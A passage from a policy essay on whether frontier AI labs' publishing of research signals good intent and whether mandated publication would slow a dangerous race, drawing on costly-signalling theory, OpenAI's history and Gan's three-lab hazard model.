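The leading companies would lose what Cotra calls their "ludicrously valuable IP", the methods that set them apart from competitors. She thinks a government would have to force them to accept this. Plan A also expects objections from the leading companies, and from much of the executive branch, and it offers no compensation that would obviously win them over. Companies further behind would get the leaders' methods for free. Plan A counts this as a benefit because it spreads power among more companies and countries.

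A government strong enough to impose total transparency might also nationalise the AI companies. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A thought that officials who truly believed in superintelligence would take over the companies rather than leave it in private hands. Bostrom also expected nationalisation to become more likely once governments could see what AI could do. If that happened in several countries, the result would look very different from the many competing companies that Plan A depends on to keep power dispersed.

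The United States would also lose much of its lead over China in algorithms and, because Plan A regulates chips, in computing power. Anthropic wants to preserve that lead. It credits American limits on chip exports with holding China back, and says that Chinese labs have stayed close partly by illicitly extracting American companies' innovations. Total research transparency would give Chinese labs most of those innovations openly.

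Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), want the government and the public to see more of how labs automate AI research without America losing its lead. They want to extend that lead so that America has more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations with China.

*AI 2040* answers that a lead is valuable only to a country or company that uses it to be careful. It argues that the winner of the race will probably have a small lead and is unlikely to slow down voluntarily. If so, America would be giving up an advantage it was going to waste in return for a slowdown it could verify. China, which is behind, has an obvious reason to accept an enforced tie, but this also makes the bargain harder to sell in Washington. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed.

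Kokotajlo has since changed his view of where to begin. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he favoured regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He argued that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. This dependence also makes timing important, because if American labs published their methods before China had agreed to a ceiling, Chinese labs could use them to catch up, and China would have less reason to sign.

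Cotra expects governments to settle for a more limited system in which independent auditors examine the companies. She thinks that this could achieve a great deal, especially if the auditors worked inside the labs, but that the public would find it harder to know whether to trust the resulting AI systems.

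## Does sharing show good intent?

Under Plan A every lab would have to publish, so nobody could judge a lab's intentions by whether it published. In Tyler's network, developers share by choice, and members take this as evidence of good intent because sharing requires a sacrifice. If they are right, careful developers can recognise one another and refuse to help the rest, but otherwise the network will admit reckless developers and turn away careful ones.

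### When an expensive act is believable

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a demanding act can reveal something that nobody can observe directly. In his example, an employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree takes less effort for an able student than for a weak one. If the higher salary that comes with a degree is worth the effort for able students but not for weak ones, only able students will get degrees. The employer can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

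Making a sacrifice is therefore not enough to show good intent. A costly signal works if the wrong kind of actor would lose more than it gains by sending it, and the right kind would lose less than it gains. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to any lab, because trust brings help from other labs and gentler treatment from regulators. By publishing, a careful lab loses 6, while a reckless lab that leads the race loses 14 because it is counting on its lead to win.

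| Lab | Value of being trusted | Cost of publishing | Net gain | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Reckless and leading | 10 | 14 | −4 | No |
| Reckless and behind | 10 | 3 | 7 | Yes |

If the only reckless lab is the leader, anyone who sees a lab publish can conclude that it is careful. But a reckless lab that is behind has few findings its rivals would want, so it gains even more from publishing than the careful lab does. Once observers realise this, they will trust publishers less. If trust is then worth only 5, the careful lab stops publishing and the reckless one continues, so for a while publishing is a sign of recklessness.

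Observers could allow for this by giving credit only to leading labs that publish. They would need to know which labs are leading, which has become harder now that labs keep their strongest models to themselves. A careful lab that was behind would also be unable to show its good intent by publishing.

Whether publishing separates the careful lab from the reckless leader also depends on the value of trust. If publishing costs the careful lab 6 and the reckless leader 14, trust must be worth between 6 and 14 to both. It may be worth more to the reckless one, which has more to hide. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for the United States in convincing its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A restrained America and an aggressive one would both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would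 gain more by avoiding it, since it could go on to dominate everyone else. It would therefore accept any upfront cost that the restrained one would accept. Similarly, if trust is worth 20 to the reckless leader because it keeps inspectors away until its system is ready, that lab will publish despite the cost of 14.

Publishing may also put a careful lab at a disadvantage. Bostrom's careful developer needs its lead to finish its safety controls. If it would lose that lead by publishing, it may publish as little as the reckless leader does.

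### What silence reveals

Tyler also thought that refusing to share shows a developer is selfish. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strongly a refusal supports that conclusion.

In a hypothetical field of 100 careful labs and 100 reckless ones, a lab picked at random has a 50% chance of being careful. If 60 of the careful labs and 30 of the reckless ones share their research, then 60 of the 90 sharers are careful, or 67%. Of the 110 labs that don't share, 40 are careful, or 36%. Whether a lab shares is therefore informative about its intent, but not close to proof. A network that admitted every sharer and shunned every other lab would have one reckless member in three and would refuse to help 40 careful labs.

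Silence is even weaker evidence of recklessness when few labs of either kind share. If only 10 of the careful labs and 5 of the reckless ones share, a lab that shares still has a 67% chance of being careful, but a silent lab has a 49% chance, almost the same as before we knew whether it shared. Frontier labs in 2026 are probably closer to this case, since they rarely publish their most valuable capability research.

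Sharing can also suggest that a lab is reckless. MIRI kept its results secret because it feared that they would speed up dangerous work, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Suppose such fears lead all but 20 careful labs to keep quiet, while 40 reckless labs share because they don't worry about the consequences. A lab that shares then has a 33% chance of being careful, compared with 57% for a lab that stays silent. An observer can't interpret silence without knowing why labs keep quiet, which is much of what the observer was trying to find out.

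Withholding safety research is better evidence of selfishness than withholding capabilities research. A lab can plausibly say that a new training method is too dangerous to publish, but it is harder to say this about a method that only makes systems safer.

Counting a lab's papers is less useful for judging its intent than one might expect. The tenth paper usually comes from the same publication policy as the first, so ten papers are not ten independent pieces of evidence about the lab's character.

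### Ordinary reasons to publish

Labs also publish because it benefits them. The best-known reason is recruitment, which Bostrom thought especially strong for the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. He mentioned several other reasons. A company that does original research builds the skill to understand and use other people's discoveries. Its managers can compare their staff's work with outside standards. And since copying an idea takes time and effort, the company that had the idea first may have a brief monopoly even after publishing it.

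A company can also profit from publishing an idea if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach ore in its own deposits and benefits even if other mining companies copy the technique. A software company may give away a program and charge for technical support. An AI developer that rents out computing power could likewise gain from publishing a method that makes customers want more computing power.

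These benefits offset part of what a developer loses by publishing. If better recruits are worth 5 to the reckless leader, its net loss falls from 14 to 9. That is less than the 10 it gains from being trusted, so it publishes.

Careful and reckless labs both want to hire good researchers, so publishing to attract them does little to show which kind a lab is. This commercial motive does not show that a lab is reckless, since the lab may also have good intentions.

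### OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI is an unusually good test because litigation has revealed what its founders told one another, which can be compared with what they told the public. OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit, and promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world.

OpenAI also published while it was behind. On the day OpenAI was announced, Musk told the team that it was "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" and that hiring the best people was its most important task. Three days earlier, he had written of the announcement, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Both emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on LessWrong. In November, Brockman had wanted wording that would appeal to the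 researchers OpenAI hoped to hire. He thought the best way to become a leading research institution was to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely.

Sutskever gave the same reason for sharing in his January 2016 email. The founders may still have sincerely wanted to benefit everyone. In June 2015, Altman told Musk privately that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that AI should empower individuals. But he was also asking Musk to help run the project, so even their private emails were partly meant to persuade.

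The founders had qualified their openness from the start. Altman expected to keep discussing which work to open-source, and in November 2015 he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release with a line saying that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". That line on OpenAI's own page today does not include the word "safely". In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman proposed answering that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, and Musk approved.

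Over the next few years, OpenAI's needs changed. In February 2016 Sutskever thought that progress in AI depended mainly on ideas from top people, and less on huge computer clusters. Publishing helped attract those people. But in early 2017, according to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised that AGI would need vast amounts of computing power, costing billions of dollars a year. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in it, and by 2024 the total had passed $13 billion, according to The Fletcher School. In return, Microsoft would receive a share of future profits, up to 100 times its initial investment. A company with such obligations has much more to lose by giving its findings to competitors.

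In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future, and that it expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, the details of its training data and the number of chips it had used, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that competition was the main reason and that safety would become an important one as models grew more capable. When he predicted in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, he had given only safety as the reason.

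By then OpenAI was a leader. In the earlier example, a reckless lab publishes when it is behind and loses 3 by doing so, and stops when it is ahead and would lose 14. OpenAI's behaviour fits this pattern, but it also fits that of a careful lab that became more afraid of misuse as its models improved. Since either kind of lab would probably have published in 2015 to attract researchers, OpenAI's early openness was weak evidence of what it would do once it had something valuable to protect.

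OpenAI's latest statement of its aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), contains no promise to publish research. Altman did promise to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, the kind of openness that Sutskever had said mattered. He also called OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect. If he was right, one of the best-known examples of a lab withholding its work out of caution was a mistake, although OpenAI could hardly have known that in 2019.

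OpenAI has not become more secretive in every respect. In November 2026, when it was near the front of the race, Pachocki published training figures that gave competitors some idea of its position. Publishing them is probably better evidence of good intent than OpenAI's early papers, because the company had more to lose by then. But the figures disclosed its progress and not its methods, so the loss was limited.

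### Promises that a lab can take back

Bostrom argued that a reversible policy of openness cannot be a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. A lab cannot recall a paper that others have read, but it can stop publishing new ones, and the findings it makes just before the end of the race are likely to matter most. A lab can therefore earn trust by publishing while it has little to lose, then stop once publishing would mean giving up a large advantage.

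*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classified costly signals by when the sender bears the cost. It applied four categories from international relations research to governments and AI companies.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
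| Sunk | At once, whatever it does afterwards | Building expensive testing facilities |
| Installment | In the future, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once, but it may recover some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret |

Publishing a valuable finding is a sunk cost, so it doesn't stop the lab from becoming secretive later. A promise to continue publishing constrains the lab only if breaking the promise would hurt the lab.

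Patell and Guest identified two reasons why a signal sent today may be a poor guide to future behaviour. The first, which they called the power shift problem, is that an actor may behave differently once it is far more powerful. A fine or a loss of reputation that deters a company today might seem trivial to the owner of a very advanced AI system. The second, the type shift problem, is that the actor may change, because new people take over or the same people change their goals. At OpenAI, for example, Musk left in February 2018 and large investors arrived the following year. Someone who understood the founders' intentions perfectly in 2015 still could not have known who would influence the company in 2023.

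The analysis concerns a country that might become too strong for anyone to punish. Courts, regulators and customers can still punish a lab, so its promises can be more believable than such a country's, at least until its systems make it too powerful to punish.

One remedy Patell and Guest propose is escrow, in which a neutral party holds a lab's valuable assets and returns them only if the lab keeps its word. Suppose a lab deposits 12 and promises to continue sharing. A careful lab keeps its promise and gets the deposit back. A reckless lab that plans to break its promise forfeits 12, which is more than the 10 it gains from being trusted. But if breaking the promise would also win the lab a race worth 100, the deposit would have to exceed 110. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the gain from breaking such a promise may be too large for any realistic deposit to outweigh.

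### Audits, pledges and delays

An outside audit can distinguish careful labs from reckless ones without giving rivals any capability research. Askell and colleagues pointed out that customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they won't reliably pay more for a safer one. If an auditor can judge it for them, careful labs have a reason to agree to an audit and reckless labs have a reason to avoid one.

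How well an outside audit shows good intent depends on how often the auditor catches a reckless lab. Suppose an audit costs any lab 2 in staff time, passing earns trust worth 10, and failing loses the lab 10 in fines and customers. A careful lab that is certain to pass gains 8. If the auditor catches reckless labs half the time, a reckless lab loses 2 on average and will refuse the audit. If the auditor catches them only a quarter of the time, a reckless lab gains 3 on average and will volunteer. The companies that signed the White House Accord promised outside audits but did not agree on a common auditor, so a reckless company could look for a lenient auditor.

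Pledges have a poor record so far. OpenAI's charter promised that the company would stop competing with a safety-conscious AGI project and help it instead, typically if the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Euronews (2026) noticed that OpenAI's 2026 principles don't mention this promise. The principles say OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before it goes further, but they don't specify what would trigger that collaboration. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, after including it in every earlier filing.

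In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, wrote in a LinkedIn message that this meant nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". On a more sympathetic interpretation, a lab that keeps a strict promise while its rivals cut corners may lose, so it may be more honest to promise only what it can keep. But such a pledge lapses when a competitor is reckless, which is when people most need somebody to be careful.

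In early 2026, Anthropic also gave up its unilateral commitment to pause and said it would race its rivals instead of delaying risky AI, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*.

A pledge is stronger if someone other than the company's executives can enforce it. OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee that is supposed to be able to stop the company from releasing a model, and its directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, considers the committee's responsibility critical but doubts how much power it really has. The clearest evidence of that power would be a case in which the committee blocked a release the executives wanted.

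A company that delays a product gives up revenue and cannot recover the lost time. Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back until another company had released something similar. CSET treated this delay as an installment cost that showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid a frantic race. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has since said that the company gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. The delay is a more convincing signal than a paper published for recruitment, because a company that cared only about winning customers would not have wanted to delay. But a company may also delay a product because it isn't ready, and the claim that Anthropic lost the lead this way comes from Amodei, who benefits most if people believe it.

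Anthropic's later restrictions have drawn mixed reactions. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, the company published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. This combined a costly delay with considerable openness about risk. When Anthropic later released Fable 5, it secretly gave some users answers from a weaker model if their requests looked like attempts at distillation, which is training one model on a stronger model's outputs. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that AI researchers saw this as an attempt to hold back open-source research and concentrate power in private companies. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible to users. The researchers' reaction suggests that a lab should at least announce its restrictions if it wants people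 to see them as caution.

The most expensive recent act by a frontier lab concerned the use of its model, not publishing. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that President Trump announced a ban on the company's tools across the government, and that the defence secretary said he would designate it a supply chain risk and forbid military contractors to do business with it. Anthropic may not have expected so severe a response, in which case the response is weaker evidence of what it was willing to lose. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* similarly warns that not all signals are intentional. Still, Anthropic held to its refusal under heavy pressure, which is good evidence that it cares how governments use its models. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would slow down for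 safety, since during the same dispute the company gave up its commitment to pause.

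## Does sharing findings speed up or slow down the race?

Even a well-intentioned lab may hurry if it expects a rival to overtake it. Sharing findings could speed up progress or slow it down. It makes research more productive, because labs don't have to rediscover what others already know, but also less rewarding, because a lab gains less from a discovery that its rivals can use. Suppose sharing makes research 30% more productive. If labs then do 10% less research, progress speeds up by 17%, but if they do 30% less, progress slows by 9%.

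### The economics of open research

Bostrom reviewed what economists know about these effects and could not say whether, in general, a law or custom that pushed every developer to be more open would speed up research or slow it down. With more openness, researchers would duplicate less work, and companies would spend less time and money dealing with one another's patents. But economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that companies invest in new ideas partly because they expect a temporary monopoly on them, so companies that expected to share their findings might spend less on research.

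A single lab that decides to publish more is more likely to speed up progress. Its rivals can still keep their own discoveries secret, so they have as much reason to invest as before, and they also get the lab's findings. Bostrom thought this most plausible for theory and better methods, and less so for a finished product that competes with commercial ones. But he also noted a 2003 growth model in which innovations that someone gives away can displace so much commercial innovation that growth slows.

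Bostrom treated a fall in research spending as a possible drawback of openness, but it is the main benefit for anyone who wants to slow the race. Plan A relies on this effect, predicting that companies will lose interest in improvements they have to publish.

### A model of three labs

The size of this effect depends on why labs hurry. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

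Each lab divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability research. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever it chooses.

Gan represents the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful model and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both parts. In Gan's baseline, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

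Slowing down therefore lets a lab reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but the lab also spends more months exposed to the risks of the models it already has. With Gan's figures, the benefit outweighs the added risk. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth a fixed amount, and one lab also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that arrives a year before two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, rather than a third of the time.

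### When a lab will accept a month's delay

The model's central calculation is how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard for a lab to accept the delay, which depends on four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *r* | Discount rate, the value lost by arriving a month later | 0.25% |
| *κ* | How strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize | 0.075 |
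| *π* | The prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain | 0.5 |

Suppose the three labs are level, and one considers arriving a month later while the others carry on. Its earnings come a month later, which lowers their value by *r*, or 0.25%. The month's head start also multiplies each rival's odds against it by about 1.08, so its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. Because the prize is worth three times as much as the business each lab keeps anyway, this lower chance reduces the lab's expected gain by about 2.5%, or *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Altogether, the delay reduces the lab's expected gain by 2.75%.

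In return, the hazard falls, but only at this lab. Let *V* be the reduction in total hazard if all the labs arrived a month later. Each lab causes one *N*th of the hazard, so a lab that delays alone achieves a reduction of only *V*/*N*. It accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for a racing lab:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

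With the baseline values, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month.

If a common rule makes every lab delay together, nobody falls behind and the labs get the whole reduction *V*. Their only loss is earning their money later, so they should accept the delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25% a month. A racing lab therefore needs a reduction 33 times as large before it will wait. If a month's delay would reduce the hazard by 2%, all three labs would be better off waiting together, yet each would refuse to wait alone.

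### What immediate publication changes

Now suppose every lab publishes each capability finding immediately. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source, although it covers findings of every kind, not only software. All three labs then work from the same frontier.

A lab can no longer get ahead by doing more research, or fall behind by doing less, because each finding reaches its rivals at the same time. Its chance of winning the prize is one in three whatever it does. The 2.5% loss from falling behind disappears, so the lab loses only 0.25% by delaying.

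The lab also has to count more of the hazard. When the labs had separate frontiers, it could arrive a month earlier by raising only the hazard at its own frontier, a third of the total. With a shared frontier, it can arrive a month earlier only by bringing every lab forward a month, which raises the whole hazard. It therefore bears all the hazard that its research adds, and compares the full *V* with *r*. The threshold for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.25% to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule, even though no one sets the labs' pace.

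Gan's algebra assumes that three labs sharing their findings progress no faster than one lab that puts the same share of its computing power into research. This leaves out the productivity gain that Tyler's network depends on. If the labs' work never overlapped, pooling it would triple the research behind each advance. Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, labs that kept half their computing power in research would then finish the takeoff period in about 12.5 months instead of 18.

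In the ideal case this omission is harmless, because the labs all prefer the same slow pace and can keep to it with less research if pooling makes them more productive. But if publication is incomplete, sharing could speed up the race by making labs more productive while they still have strong reasons to hurry.

### How large the slowdown could be

The table gives Gan's baseline results. Immediate publication by every lab has the same effect as the common rule without a deadline.

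| Situation | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or immediate publication by all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

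The labs have almost stopped doing capability research when they spend only 0.06% of their computing power on it. They still progress because their computing power keeps growing. After 69 months it has doubled eleven and a half times, so 0.06% of it is more than a lab's entire supply at the start. Companies probably wouldn't keep buying chips at this rate for almost six years if their models were improving so slowly.

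The contest for the prize causes much of the danger. Ending it while the labs still ignore part of the hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. If the labs instead take full account of the hazard but still compete for the prize, the probability falls only to 33%. Ideal publication removes both problems, so it does as well as the common rule.

Many people expect a probability of catastrophe far below 75%, so Gan repeated the calculation with 25%. The common rule then lowers the probability to 3.8%, and a racing lab accepts a one-month delay if the delay reduces the hazard by at least 1.7%. The race still makes labs hurry too much, but less than in the 75% case.

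These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example". To work out how much safety research helps, Gan used a guess from the same source that a system of risk limits could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and chose *κ* to produce that result. The first row of the table is therefore mostly an input. The model produces the other rows, which show how labs with those incentives would behave under different rules.

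Competition may also matter much less if the danger is low. In the model, if racing carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, labs would put at least half their computing power into research even without a reward for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these estimates, unlike the model, do not assume a full-speed takeoff. Someone who accepts such a low figure for the takeoff period has less reason to think competition explains the labs' speed, and less to gain from slowing them down.

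### Late, partial and unenforced publication

Real labs rarely publish a valuable finding immediately. If a lab can use its findings for some months before publishing them, it can still get ahead, which brings back part of the contest. With Gan's value of *κ*, a lab six months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 44% chance of winning the prize. An embargo like the one Google DeepMind placed on strategic papers could therefore preserve much of the reward for hurrying, if the withheld findings are good enough to put the lab that far ahead.

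The same happens if a lab publishes most of its research and keeps the rest private. It can build on everything its rivals have published and add something they don't have. The private part may be small, but the lab has a reason to work fastest on it.

Each lab would be strongly tempted to pull ahead in secret. Once the labs have slowed to the coordinated pace, another month's delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25%. A lab that secretly pulled a month ahead would bear about a third of the added hazard, or 0.08%, and would gain 2.75%. Publication makes hurrying pointless only while the labs keep publishing, and nothing in Gan's model forces them to.

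The AI Futures Project has suggested a limited way to enforce publication. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, and publish the code and results, with a few exceptions. Auditors would check that the company had published each experiment, so they would not need to decide whether it counted as safety or capability research. A company could still use this computing power for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

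This applies Gan's incentive to part of a lab. It is easier to enforce than a rule that covers everything, but the lab could still do private capability research with any computing power not reserved for safety or customers. The rule could also make the safety research less useful, because a lab that has to publish every detail may not test its best systems, to avoid revealing how they work. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve some redactions but still make sure that any progress in capabilities became public.

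### When a foreign rival can read the findings

Gan's model of three labs has no foreign competitors. If American labs publish for everyone and a Chinese lab does not, the Chinese lab becomes the secretive developer from Tyler's argument.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considered a country six months behind the leader that does its own research and also absorbs the leader's discoveries. Gan calculated that 81% of the follower's initial progress would come from the leader's knowledge. Nobody has measured this figure, which follows from assuming that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than six months because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes and must rely more on its own slower research.

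Publishing findings would presumably help the follower learn faster. In a simplified version of Gan's formula, doubling the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. The true reduction could be larger, because a follower that learned faster would probably have started closer behind.

A more serious problem is that slowing down could let a foreign rival take the lead. To stay ahead throughout the takeoff period, the leading country must keep about 0.85% of its computing power in capability research. If the share falls to 0.5%, the rival overtakes it after about 20 months. The ideal pace for the three labs uses only 0.06%, so a rival that kept going at full speed would overtake them 12 to 20 months after they slowed down. The labs therefore can't achieve the 69-month takeoff period and the 6% chance of catastrophe unless the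 rival slows down too.

How much this weakens the case for publishing depends on whether that rival wants to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, American labs have more room to slow down than they do in the model. But a government could change its plans once its companies had the methods to catch up. Plan A deals with this problem by making both countries publish, which Gan's result also seems to require.

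### Who has the last finding

Bostrom feared that shared knowledge would intensify the race, whereas in Gan's ideal case it removes the reason to race. Both accept that labs with the same knowledge will be close together, but they disagree about whether one lab can still pull ahead.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the winner adds "a single final insight to a shared corpus of ideas". The labs have all published their earlier findings, but the winner uses the last one before the others can. The more the labs have shared, the more of them could make that last finding, and each has reason to hurry. In Gan's ideal case, every lab receives the last finding as soon as one lab makes it, so it cannot decide the race. The two predictions are compatible because they assume different things about whether labs share the decisive finding.

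Even in Gan's contest, being close makes speed slightly more valuable if labs can still act alone. Gaining a month raises a lab's chance of winning from 50% to 51.9% if it is level with its rival, and from 71.1% to 72.6% if it is already a year ahead. The effect is much larger if a small lead becomes more decisive. Doubling *κ* pushes the three racing labs to put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and raises the probability of catastrophe to 81%.

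Bostrom's assumption seems closer to how labs would behave near the end of a race. A lab would gain most by withholding the last finding, so one that intended to cheat only once would wait for it. Withholding it matters less if AI improves gradually, because the final improvement gives its owner only a small advantage and rivals may reach it within weeks. But if one discovery can suddenly turn a good system into an overwhelmingly powerful one, publishing everything up to that point offers little protection.

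Labs that share all their findings could still get ahead of each other by buying more chips. Gan assumes that every lab has the same computing power, growing at a fixed rate, so labs that share everything finish together. But a published method is most useful to the lab that can run it on the largest scale. If labs published everything, they might therefore compete for computing power instead of better methods. Plan A limits this by regulating chips as well as research, but a publishing agreement between labs would not.

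Evidence about how people behave in a close race is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

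Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to unsafe choices in the comparison planned in advance. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more often than those who were ahead. This second pattern was weaker. It was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves.

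If labs behaved like these players, sharing could make the labs that are behind less desperate, but it would also remove the leader's reason to relax. The net effect on safety is unclear. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment did not test Gan's claim that labs hurry because others bear part of the danger.

### More labs in the race

Publishing can also bring new developers into the race, because they no longer have to make every discovery themselves. In Gan's model of private research, more labs mean a faster race. With two labs, each requires a 5% reduction in hazard before it will accept a month's delay, rising to 8.25% with three labs and 10.6% with four. This is because each lab has more rivals to win the prize from and causes a smaller share of the total hazard.

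Gan calculated that the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four, assuming that the total hazard at a given pace of research is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, each lab may do less research, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

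Above a certain market size, the firms in the model keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper about the race to AGI, similarly argues that everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each side compares its options. The fear of coming second then determines what each side chooses. Sharing findings would weaken this fear only if it made coming second less harmful.

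Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that it can reduce the chance of disaster on one side of the critical market size and increase it on the other. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors may use the extra resources for safety as well as speed. Shared findings work somewhat like extra resources, since a lab that receives a method for free can spend the money it saves on something else. A small group of labs might therefore spend some of the savings on safety, while labs in a crowded field would be more likely to spend them on speed.

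In Gan's ideal case, the number of labs makes no difference because the condition for accepting delay is simply *r*. New developers that publish everything do not make the others hurry. But late or partial publication can attract new developers without removing the contest between them, so it could produce a faster race than secrecy would.

### One lab acting alone

Few labs would want to be the only one that publishes. Gan did not calculate this case, but the model suggests that the lab would have less reason to hurry, since its findings could no longer put it ahead. Its rivals would have its findings as well as their own private research, which could still give them a lead. This agrees with Bostrom's view that openness by a single lab is more likely to speed up research than an openness rule that applies to all labs.

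Gan calculated what happens if only one of the three labs slows down. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction if all three labs had to follow the same rule. If the lab instead cuts its research to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do so. That is 30% of the possible reduction, a slightly larger share.

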